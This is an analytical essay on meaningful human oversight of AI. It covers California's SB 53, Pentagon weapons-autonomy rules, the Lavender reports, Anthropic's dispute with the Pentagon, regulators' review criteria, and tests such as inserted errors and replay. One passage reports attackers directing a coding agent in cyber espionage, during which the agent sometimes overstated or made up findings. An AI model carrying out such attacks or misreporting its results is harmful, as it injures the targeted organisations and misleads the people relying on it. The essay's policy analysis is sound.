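Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which the phrase is hard to apply. Attackers, whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, used the company's coding agent against about 30 organisations and succeeded against a few. The Decoder reports that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that the attackers had to step in only at "a few critical decision points". Anthropic put the number of these points at perhaps four to six per campaign. People chose the targets, approved each move to a more serious stage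 and decided what data to keep.

The campaign took place before SB 53 took effect, and nobody has reported deaths or losses on the scale that the law requires. If a similar operation shut down a port next year and cost $2 billion, whether it counted under the middle row of the table would depend on what counts as meaningful human oversight.

If oversight is meaningful when it changes what the model does, these operators' oversight was meaningful. They could stop the campaign at every stage, and they had to check the agent's results because it sometimes overstated or made up findings. A script that always answered "yes" would have chased false leads. The operators were not nominal, so the $2 billion attack would fall outside this part of the definition.

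The alternative reading is that oversight is meaningful only when it could protect someone. A malicious operator's direction protects no one, since the person deciding whether to continue is trying to cause the harm. "Oversight" and "supervision" usually imply that someone is responsible for keeping an activity within bounds. The law's purpose also supports this reading. The port loses the same $2 billion whether the hacker pays close attention or stops watching, so it would be odd if paying attention made the attack less of a catastrophic risk.

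The statute's structure favours the first reading. California's legislature put an oversight condition on cyberattacks but not on help with weapons, so it knew how to cover harm that a person directs and chose not to for cyberattacks. If a criminal's direction never counted as oversight, nearly every deliberate attack using a model would qualify, and the condition would matter only when a well-meaning overseer failed. The legislature may have thought that criminal law already dealt with human hackers.

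A prosecutor could get around this by arguing that "conduct" means each intrusion rather than the whole campaign. An operator who gives four approvals in a campaign of several thousand actions has directed the campaign, but perhaps nobody looked at a particular intrusion before, during or after it. On that reading, much of the 80 to 90 percent went unsupervised, whatever the attackers' motives. This seems the most promising argument for covering such a case, because it does not require "meaningful" to mean "well-intentioned".

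### How the Pentagon classifies weapons

Neither state's definition covers lawful activity by the federal government (Davis Polk notes this of New York's), so other rules govern the American military's use of AI. The main one is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. The current version is dated 25 January 2023 (AGORA, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, 2023).

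The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes the directive's classes of weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. An operator monitors some autonomous weapons and can halt an attack.

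| Class | Operator's part | Senior review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the targets | Not needed, unless the weapon also has an autonomous mode |
| Autonomous, with a supervisor | Watches and can halt an attack | Needed, except for certain defensive uses |
| Autonomous, without a supervisor | Activates the weapon | Needed, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

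Senior review requires top Pentagon officials to approve a weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. Exceptions include supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and those that protect deployed drones (DefenseScoop, 2023). In both cases, the weapon may select equipment, such as incoming missiles, but not people. The Pentagon can also waive the review in an emergency, and Human Rights Watch (2023) has urged it to limit waivers.

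The review matters because the directive relies on it instead of a ban. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 update, notes that the directive neither prohibits autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". The Congressional Research Service says the same of the current version.

Two details make the directive harder to evade. A weapon with an autonomous mode needs review even if its crews always select the targets themselves, so a manufacturer can't avoid review by promising that nobody will use the mode. The 2023 version dropped the word "human" before "operator", but Human Rights Watch notes that it defines an operator as a person. An AI reviewer like those that now approve coding agents' actions therefore could not keep a weapon in the semi-autonomous class.

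### Accepting a target in seconds

Suppose software scans drone footage and proposes 240 targets in a shift. The operator sees an image, a location and a confidence score for each target, and has 15 seconds to accept or reject it. The weapon can fire only if the operator accepts the target. The operator spends an hour on the list and accepts 239.

Under the directive this weapon is semi-autonomous, because it is designed to wait for an operator's decision. The definition allows software to find, identify and prioritise possible targets, provided that an operator keeps control over the decision to select them. It sets no minimum time for that decision, and how often the operator disagrees with the software does not affect the classification. The Pentagon classifies a weapon by its design before anyone uses it, so this weapon remains semi-autonomous even if the operator accepts targets without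 examining them and the software in effect chooses them.

A weapon might instead pick its own 240 targets while a supervisor watches and stops 30 attacks. This supervisor has prevented far more mistakes than the hurried operator, yet the weapon is classed as autonomous and probably needs senior review. This is the same reversal as between approval and veto on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but with more at stake. The classification also affects what Congress learns, because a 2024 law requires the Pentagon to report each year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Those reports do not have to include the weapon with the hurried operator.

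The software might fall outside the directive's classes altogether. If it only sends a list of targets to a headquarters, and a pilot later drops an ordinary bomb on one of them, the software arguably isn't part of a weapon system, and the bomb itself can't select targets.

The directive also requires every class of weapon to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, including a judgement that the use will be careful and lawful. It does not mean manual control of the weapon.

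This adds only a little in the case of the 15-second operator. A commander can make most of those decisions before the first target appears, by choosing the area, the hours and the kinds of target. The operator could then accept each target as a formality without breaching the duty. A critic could reply that nobody can exercise appropriate judgement about whether a person is a combatant from one image and a score shown for 15 seconds. The word "appropriate" allows that argument, but it also allows the Pentagon's answer that the right level of judgement depends on the situation. A crew defending a ship from missiles has only seconds, so a fixed minimum of five minutes per target would make the defence useless.

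*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions and warns that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition is clear enough in the case of the 15-second operator, but it puts the system in the same category whether or not the operator is paying attention.

### Rapid target approval in Gaza

Reporting from Gaza describes something close to this case, although the American directive does not apply to Israel. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that they said used AI to mark suspected militants. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and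 called the human role a "stamp of approval". According to the report, the army had checked a sample and knew that about 10 percent of the identifications were wrong.

At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 37,000 targets in about 206 hours. If the 10 percent figure held for the whole list, it would contain about 3,700 mistakes, and a check of a target's sex would catch very few of them. (The army did not necessarily attack everyone whom the system marked.)

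The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army could attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the conditions of international law.

The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check either account against the army's records. The report's specific detail and the number of officers give it some weight. A rule that analysts must examine each target does not show that they did so in the weeks when the lists were longest. Both accounts put a person between the software and the attack, so under the American test of who selects the targets, a 20-second check and a full investigation would lead to the same class. The law of war does distinguish between them, because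 it requires attackers to take feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians, but investigators would normally apply it after the attack.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The same definitions were central to a contract dispute in 2026. The Pentagon had been using Anthropic's model, Claude, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and warfare.

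The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed more than their similar wording suggested. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic replied that the latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on preventing Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described these as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and select and attack targets automatically.

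Parnell's phrase excludes very little, because a commander who decides to launch a weapon is involved even if the weapon then finds its own targets. Most autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 therefore operate with some human involvement. Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran's missile cities* reports that Pentagon officials also said humans remain in the loop for lethal decisions. The directive does not require this, though it may well be current practice, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive as long as it notifies Congress.

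Anthropic's wording leaves a gap of its own, because of the word "entirely". A single person who accepts each target is still in the loop. (Companies' thresholds for fully automated research have a similar weakness.)

| Arrangement | Under "all lawful uses" | Under Anthropic's restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude proposes targets and an operator accepts each in seconds | Allowed if lawful | Probably allowed |
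| Claude selects targets and a supervisor can halt the attack | Allowed if lawful | Unclear |
| Claude selects targets and nobody watches | Allowed if lawful | Prohibited |

The two contracts would probably have permitted the same thing when a nominal operator was present. They differed over weapons that act without waiting for human approval. Anthropic's reason for its restriction would support a stricter rule than the one it wrote. Amodei objected that today's models are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, and an operator who approves everything doesn't make a model more reliable.

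Anthropic would also have struggled to enforce the restriction, however it was worded. The district court found that the restriction was purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Even if the contract had required five minutes of review for each target, Anthropic would have had to trust the military's reports that the reviews took place.

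The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier having any say. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception, which would have made the company an approver. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Still, it was reasonable for the Pentagon not to want a private company deciding, during a missile attack, whether a weapon may fire.

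The Next Web (2026), citing emails in the court record, reports that Michael called the proposed guardrails "just not workable" and rejected a distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. That rejection is a little surprising, since his department's directive exempts some supervised weapons from senior review when they defend bases, vehicles and drones.

### Where the dispute stands

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two statutes, and the courts have disagreed.

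The district court in California ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the designation violated the first statute. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting under the second statute (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and one of the three judges dissented.

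On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

Neither court had to decide what makes a weapon fully autonomous, or how much an operator must do to keep a weapon from counting as one. Hegseth's 9 January memorandum requires the Pentagon's AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", and neither ruling set it aside. If a supplier accepts those terms, the law and Directive 3000.09 define the operator's role, rather than the contract.

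## Testing whether a person's part is real

Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon stays in the same class whether its operator studies every target or accepts them all unread. To tell the two operators apart, a rule has to consider what the person is able to do and what difference they make. For the lender's employee who confirms loan refusals, that means checking five things:

- **Authority.** The employee can turn a refusal into an approval without needing permission or risking punishment.
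- **Competence.** The employee understands what the score measures and where it tends to go wrong.
- **Information.** The employee sees something beyond the software's output, such as bank statements or a letter from the applicant.
- **Time.** The employee has long enough to use that information in each case.
- **Effect.** When the software is wrong, the outcome changes because the employee is there.

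An employee can have authority, competence, information and time and still confirm every refusal, so only the employee's effect on decisions separates a real reviewer from a nominal one. An inspector can check the first four from a contract, a training record, a screen and a staffing plan, but needs an experiment to measure effect. This is probably why rules concentrate on the first four.

### What three regulators require

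Britain's ICO, California's privacy agency and the US FDA each have a 2026 text on what makes a person's review count.

| Part of the test | ICO draft guidance | California's privacy rules | FDA guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Authority to make or change the decision | The professional makes the final decision |
| Competence | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Knowing how to interpret and use the output | Enough training to understand the basis of the recommendation |
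| Information | The data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information | The patient's details, the method, the evidence for it and any missing data |
| Time | Review before the decision takes effect, with no rule on workload | Not mentioned, but the agency considers it part of "analyze" | Software for time-critical decisions fails |
| Effect | Review at a point that ensures "actual impact on the outcome" | Not required | Not required |

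The ICO also tells organisations to record how the reviewer was involved in each decision. Neither designing the software nor typing in the data counts as involvement.

The phrase "actual impact on the outcome" comes closest to requiring that the reviewer have an effect. Read literally, it would exclude a reviewer who carefully checked 500 good recommendations and rightly agreed with all of them. The ICO presumably means that the reviewer could have changed the outcome. In its report on employers, the ICO asks whether a human "can exercise real influence", which depends mostly on authority and competence.

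The ICO's wording on information is also rather narrow, because the data behind a decision may be wrong. Michigan's fraud investigators could have considered all the data their system used and still missed that the agency had averaged people's wages.

These criteria could still change. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0*, published on 13 November 2026, still listed the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. In *AI and recruitment the ICO is watching*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice.

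Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. Without such a reviewer, a business that uses automated technology for a significant decision must notify people beforehand, let them opt out and give them access to information about its use. The definition works like the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR, since a qualifying reviewer takes a decision out of the rules on automated decisions.

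In *FSOR Appendix B*, the CPPA answered complaints about this definition from both sides. Some critics feared that a company could escape the rules if a human had "even glancing involvement", and asked the agency to require that reviewers have sufficient time and resources. The agency refused because it considers both part of analysing an output. Some businesses wanted the definition to cover a reviewer who was equipped to analyse outputs "when appropriate" but did not review each one. The agency refused that too, and called its definition a "performance-based standard".

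The definition rules out the crudest nominal reviewers. A doctor who signs a denial every 1.2 seconds, as Cigna's did, is not analysing anything. But the standard covers how the person performs the review, not whether the review affects the decision. An employee who spends ten minutes on each file and then always follows the score, because they trust it more than their own judgement, would satisfy all three conditions.

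The FDA examines the software rather than the reviewer. Decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria, one of which is that a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA's nonbinding *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, describe the data behind it, and point out anything missing from the patient's record. In one of its examples, software lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match the criteria in clinical guidelines. A doctor can check that match but couldn't check a score given without an explanation.

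The FDA is also the strictest of the three about time pressure. It considers that professionals making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that urgency increases automation bias. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble can therefore avoid the FDA's oversight, but software that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours is a regulated device. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency still has not said when a decision becomes time-critical.

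A decision that isn't meant to be urgent can also be rushed in practice. If a clinic gives its doctors 90 seconds per recommendation, the software keeps its regulatory status, because the FDA looks at the intended use. The agency says some developers may need usability tests to show that professionals can review the basis for a recommendation. Otherwise, none of the three regulators asks for an experiment.

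### Experiments on reviewers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory system. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. They added numbers for five minutes and played a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent, while the "fair" models used neither attribute.

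In the summer of 2023, researchers had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each choose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw recommendations from a fair model and 477 saw recommendations from a generic one. The screen showed how the model had graded each characteristic, and the researchers warned the group with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

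The professionals were equally likely to follow the generic models and the fair ones, and their oversight did not stop the generic models from discriminating. The fair models reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode recommendations that did not suit their preferences.

These reviewers had the authority to choose, relevant experience and a warning about the exact fault. In an early abstract of the study, Gaudeul and colleagues reported that overseers followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, close to the roughly 50 percent expected from picking between two applicants at random. The professionals therefore rejected many recommendations rather than rubber-stamping them, but this did not remove the discrimination.

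Money may explain some of this. The researchers paid the professionals based on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The generic models predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones in the researchers' checks (about 91 percent against 85 percent), so following the discriminatory advice could earn the professionals more. Real employers create similar pressures, and professionals in follow-up interviews and workshops said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted better guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers this guidance, along with data on their own performance and possible biases.

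*No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 University of Washington experiment, found a stronger influence. Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues had 528 participants screen CVs with simulated AI recommendations. With no recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group, up to 90 percent of the time. The researchers had matched the CVs for quality, so participants may have used the recommendation to break a tie. They might resist more if the AI preferred a plainly worse candidate.

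Both experiments used artificial tasks. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who study recruitment in Denmark, note that few studies compare the fairness of human, AI and combined hiring decisions.

### Ben Green's argument and the reply

Ben Green, who called oversight policies a loophole for flawed algorithms, builds on findings like these in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. If so, the overseer prevents little harm but gives the agency an answer to its critics and someone to blame for the remaining errors. On this argument, a weak oversight rule may be worse than none, because without it the agency might have had to abandon the tool.

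Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit the justification and the evidence to public review before adopting the algorithm. Walter (2023) made a similar proposal for the EU AI Act in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW. Under that proposal, nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or increases it.

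Some reviewers do catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scored the risk in each case to help staff decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault had produced some wrong scores, and the researchers could work out the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

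The likely reason is that the hotline staff knew what the caller had alleged, which the software did not use, while the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw only the characteristics available to the models. Those professionals therefore had little independent basis for spotting a bad prediction.

The design of the review can also reduce overreliance on the AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion, such as having them decide before they see it. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than simply explaining the suggestion did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which suggests that a company choosing review software by staff satisfaction would pick a less effective design.

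This evidence counters the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but not Green's claim about legitimacy. If a rule only requires a reviewer, an agency can cite the Allegheny result in its favor without giving its own staff any independent information. Green's demand for evidence is reasonable, and an agency with good reviewers should be able to meet it.

### Why the override rate is not enough

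The override rate is the easiest evidence to produce because most systems already log it. Suppose a reviewer changes 50 of 10,000 decisions, a rate of 0.5 percent. At least three situations could produce that rate.

| Situation | Errors by the system | Errors the reviewer corrects | Good decisions the reviewer spoils | Wrong decisions left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good system, careful reviewer | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
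| Poor system, inattentive reviewer | 500 | 50 | 0 | 450 |
| Poor system, reviewer with bad judgement | 500 | 0 | 50 | 550 |

The general relationship is:

o = e × c + (1 − e) × f

The override rate is o = ec + (1 − e)f, where e is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, c is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and f is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. If f = 0, a careful reviewer who catches every error when e = 0.005 has the same override rate, 0.005, as an inattentive one who catches a tenth of the errors when e = 0.05. Calculating c from o therefore requires knowing both e and f.

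A high rejection rate is no more reassuring than a low one. If the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study followed 55 percent of the advice, they rejected about 45 percent, yet the discrimination continued.

The rate can still help show when to investigate, especially if it changes suddenly or if one reviewer's rate differs sharply from that of colleagues who receive similar cases. In 2019 the ICO suggested that companies monitor for reviewers who routinely agree with the system and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its outputs. The second condition is needed because a careful reviewer should routinely agree with a good system.

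If a regulator set a minimum override rate of 2 percent, the careful reviewer in the table would need 200 overrides but would have only 50 errors to correct. The other 150 would have to be changes to good decisions. A conscientious reviewer might make harmless changes, such as raising a credit limit from £2,000 to £2,010. A company could also set its software to refuse 150 applicants it intended to accept, then have the reviewer approve them. The reviewer would then look independent in the log, although the company would have made the same loans without a reviewer.

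A maximum override rate would push reviewers to accept outputs they disagree with. Staff also learn to click "confirm" when a manager treats overrides as mistakes, or makes them justify every disagreement with the system but no agreement. The ICO advised in 2019 that reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding.

### Inserting known errors

The lender can measure c more directly by giving the reviewer some recommendations it knows are wrong. It could take 100 past applications whose proper outcome is clear, attach the opposite recommendation to each, and mix them into the ordinary queue over several weeks. The reviewer would know that the lender runs such tests, but not which cases are tests. The lender would intercept the results so that no real applicant receives a false refusal.

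If the reviewer catches 80 of the 100, the true catch rate is probably between 71 and 87 percent. The catch rate also makes the override rate more informative. Suppose the reviewer made 50 overrides in the real queue, all correct. At a catch rate of 80 percent, the system probably made about 63 errors (50 ÷ 0.8) and the reviewer missed about 13, while at 10 percent, the system probably made about 500 and the reviewer missed about 450.

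The test also needs cases with correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every inserted error. These cases measure f, the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer overrides.

Airports already test screeners in a similar way. Threat image projection software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. Anthropic's experiment did the same with dangerous permission requests. Its testers did worse later in the session, so a lender should insert errors at the end of a shift as well as the beginning.

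Testing takes a moderate amount of work. At five minutes per case, reviewing 10,000 applications takes about 833 hours, and adding 100 inserted errors and 100 correct controls would take about 17 more. Preparing those cases would probably take longer than reviewing them, since someone has to be sure of the right answers. A small employer that makes 30 hiring decisions a year could not run a useful test by itself, but the software's supplier might run one with staff from several customers.

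The hardest problem is choosing the errors. A company that wants a good result can insert absurd ones, such as an applicant born in 1826. An outside auditor could do better by using mistakes the system has actually made, but the test would still cover only known kinds of error. Staff at Michigan's agency might have caught misspelled names and duplicated claims in a test and still missed the averaged wages.

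Reviewers may also notice the test. Inserted cases can look slightly odd, with an old date format or a missing attachment, and reviewers may warn each other. Even a well-hidden test changes behaviour if it makes errors more common than usual. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. The participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did. A reviewer who meets an inserted error every hour may therefore be much more alert than one who meets a real error every month, and the test would then overstate the catch rate in ordinary work. A company can insert errors permanently to keep reviewers alert as well as to measure their catch rate.

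Some decisions have no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of fairness in hiring. EU discrimination law depends heavily on context and judges' intuition, so it can be hard to say whether an overseer who accepted a ranking was wrong, let alone whether automation bias was the cause. Inserting errors to test a reviewer works best when the errors are factual, such as a debt that belongs to someone else. For contested judgements, an auditor could instead give the same cases to several reviewers, some with the recommendation and some without, and compare their decisions.

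In some jobs, it is dangerous to introduce an error to test whether the person catches it. For example, nobody should make a car run a red light on a public road to find out whether its driver is watching. A simulator or closed track is safer, but drivers there know they are being studied and may pay more attention than usual.

### Replaying cases with every answer changed to "approve"

In the replay test, an evaluator reruns recorded work in an isolated copy of the system, using a script that answers "approve" in place of every human input. Any difference in the results is the person's contribution.

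Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices and asks an employee to approve 60 payments in a week. The employee refuses two, one because its reference has a typo and the other because it would send £90,000 to a fraudster. The override rate is 3.3 percent. The replay is much more useful because it shows that the first refusal made almost no difference and the second saved £90,000.

Replay adds less information when a reviewer only accepts or rejects finished recommendations. The log already contains each recommendation and outcome, so the replay only reverses the overrides. In the 10,000-decision example, it would change 50 results for both the careful reviewer and the inattentive one. The 450 missed errors would stay hidden because they appear in both the log and the replay.

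The remedy is to combine the two tests. The evaluator puts 100 errors into the system and runs it once with the real reviewer and once with the script. The script might let through all 100 errors, a careful reviewer 5, and a nominal reviewer 95.

Replay is most useful when a person's early choices affect later work, as with an AI agent or a research project. A researcher who rejects one bad idea in the first week may save three months of work, although the log records only one override. These cases are also the hardest to replay. An agent may act differently on each run, so the evaluator needs many runs to separate the person's effect from chance. Running 50 tasks 20 times each with real supervisors would take 1,000 supervised runs, or 500 hours at half an hour per run, and the supervisors would soon remember the tasks.

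Some of the agent's questions also can't be answered with "approve." If the agent asks which of two suppliers the employee means, the script needs another default, and a helpful one would hide part of the employee's contribution. And the copy of the system can't reproduce the outside world, so it can show that the agent would have emailed a supplier but not how the supplier would have replied.

### Rare disasters, deterrence and accountability

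A person whose job is to prevent a rare disaster can look useless in either test. Suppose a system makes a catastrophic mistake once in 100,000 cases, and its supervisor would always catch it. A replay of 10,000 cases has about a 90 percent chance of containing no such mistake, and if it contains none, it will show no difference between the supervisor and the script. As a rule of thumb, when an event does not occur in n independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. After 10,000 uneventful cases, the rate of catastrophic mistakes could still be about 3 in 10,000, which is far too high if each mistake could kill people.

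Evaluators have to simulate a failure, as airlines do when they train pilots for engine failures, to see whether the supervisor notices in time and knows what to do. They cannot easily reproduce the years of uneventful work that would come before a real failure, so a good result in the simulation is an upper limit on what to expect.

A reviewer can also improve decisions without changing any, by deterring fraud. If loan brokers know that an employee might open any file, they may be less willing to send fake payslips. Replaying old applications would not detect this effect, because the brokers sent them when they expected someone to look. The lender could tell some brokers that nobody reads the files any more and compare their applications with those from other brokers, but this would invite fraud. Comparing branches that have reviewers with branches that don't is safer, though the branches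 may differ in other ways.

Accountability is easier to test. People may reasonably want someone who can explain a refusal, listen to an objection and answer for the result, even if the software is nearly always right. An auditor could pick 20 of a reviewer's decisions a week later and ask the reviewer to explain each from the file. Cigna's doctors could hardly have explained denials they had approved in batches of 50, and Uber lost in Amsterdam partly because it could not show what its reviewers knew. A reviewer who gives good explanations may be worth keeping even if a replay shows no difference, but the company should not then present that reviewer as a check on the software's errors.

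## Tiers that do not depend on a human being present

Testing whether a reviewer has any effect requires inserting errors, running replays and using a good deal of staff time. A regulator can avoid this testing by disregarding the reviewer and classifying systems by their purpose, what they can do unaided, the powers they have or the harm an error could cause.

Suppose a company's AI agent reads suppliers' invoices, matches them to orders and prepares about 300 payments a day, averaging £2,000 each. It can pay any bank account, up to £20,000 at a time. A clerk receives the payments in three batches, scrolls through the names and amounts, and presses "approve all". This takes 20 minutes a day, or four seconds per payment. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the clerk keeps the agent at Level 4.

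### Purpose and unaided ability

The agent's purpose is to pay suppliers, whatever the clerk does. It would probably not be high-risk under the EU AI Act with or without the clerk, because Annex III does not list paying invoices. The company therefore gains nothing from the nominal human, but the classification also doesn't reflect the danger, because an agent that could send £6 million a day (300 payments of £20,000) falls in the same class as one that files receipts. Purpose is a better guide in hiring or lending, where the kind of decision largely determines the kind of harm.

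An agent's purpose is also hard to determine, because customers can use one agent for many jobs. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 percent of 106 uses of AI. For example, it is unclear whether an agent that trains a company's own staff counts as part of a "vocational training institution".

A company can exploit this by declaring a narrow purpose, such as "invoice-matching assistant", and treating payment as a minor last step. One answer is to make the declaration binding. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), by Hsu, a former acting head of the agency that supervises America's national banks, Bankhwal and colleagues, proposes that banks write a profile for each agent they deploy. The profile states the agent's autonomy, its domain, its permitted and prohibited actions, and the controls around it. The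 agent must recognise requests outside its domain and stop, refuse or ask for help. The profile ceases to hold if the agent works outside those limits, as an "invoice-matching assistant" would if it sent money.

A test of unaided ability would replace the clerk with the always-approve script. The payments agent would do its job just as well, so it would land in the top tier. But the same agent without access to a bank account would land there too, because it would match invoices equally well, even though it could not lose any money. As models improve, nearly every agent would pass, and the test would stop separating dangerous agents from harmless ones.

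The company could also weaken the test by giving the agent poor instructions, leaving out a useful tool, or setting the pass mark just above what the agent achieves. AI companies that test models against their own thresholds could do the same. A regulator could compare the test result with the company's sales material, which probably describes a more capable agent.

### Powers and possible harm

Hsu and colleagues sort actions into 12 classes, from reading data to creating further agents. They mark the ninth, moving funds, as irreversible. Judging by actions alone, they consider a fully autonomous agent that can only read to be less risky than one that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. A role-based scheme would rank the read-only agent as riskier, which would be wrong for payments.

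The clerk's presence can still affect this classification, depending on how a power is defined. "Draft for a person" is a much milder class than "move funds", and the company could argue that its agent only drafts, since the clerk's click releases the money. Hsu and colleagues' comparison suggests that they would reject this argument, but their list of classes does not settle the question. A rule could settle it by attributing to the agent any action that takes effect once a person approves it, with no further work by that person.

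Basing an agent's tier on its powers gives the company a reason to remove some of them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that when a harm is irreversible and larger than the institution is willing to bear, detecting it afterwards is not enough. The agent must lack permission to take the action, or the action must go through a separate, non-agentic route with its own authorisation. The company could, for example, let the agent pay only accounts that another system has verified, and not let it add any. A fake invoice with a fraudster's account number would then fail even if the clerk pressed "approve all".

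The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has proposed a similar framework, in which software assesses each action before the agent carries it out. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that the framework is not regulatory guidance.

The obvious way to evade a tier based on an agent's powers is to split them among several agents. One agent reads the invoices, a second prepares the transfers and a third submits them. Only the third can move money, and it makes no choices. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) warns that companies may break up or rebrand high-risk systems to avoid thresholds without materially reducing the harm. Hsu and colleagues would assess the three agents together and record what they can do in combination. The rule also needs a limit on daily totals,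 since a cap of £20,000 per payment does little if the agent can make 300 payments.

A tier based on harm would start from the largest loss that could occur before anyone noticed. If the company checks its accounts every five working days, that loss is £30 million. The company could lower the figure by assuming that staff would notice within an hour, or by running the agent separately in ten subsidiaries, each with a tenth of the payments.

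The clerk's presence can also affect many harm assessments. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes MAS guidelines under which financial institutions rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and their reliance on it. Reliance takes account of the system's autonomy and the degree of human oversight, so a clerk could lower the rating. Risk managers often distinguish inherent risk, before any controls, from residual risk, after them. Basing the tier on inherent risk would prevent the clerk from lowering it.

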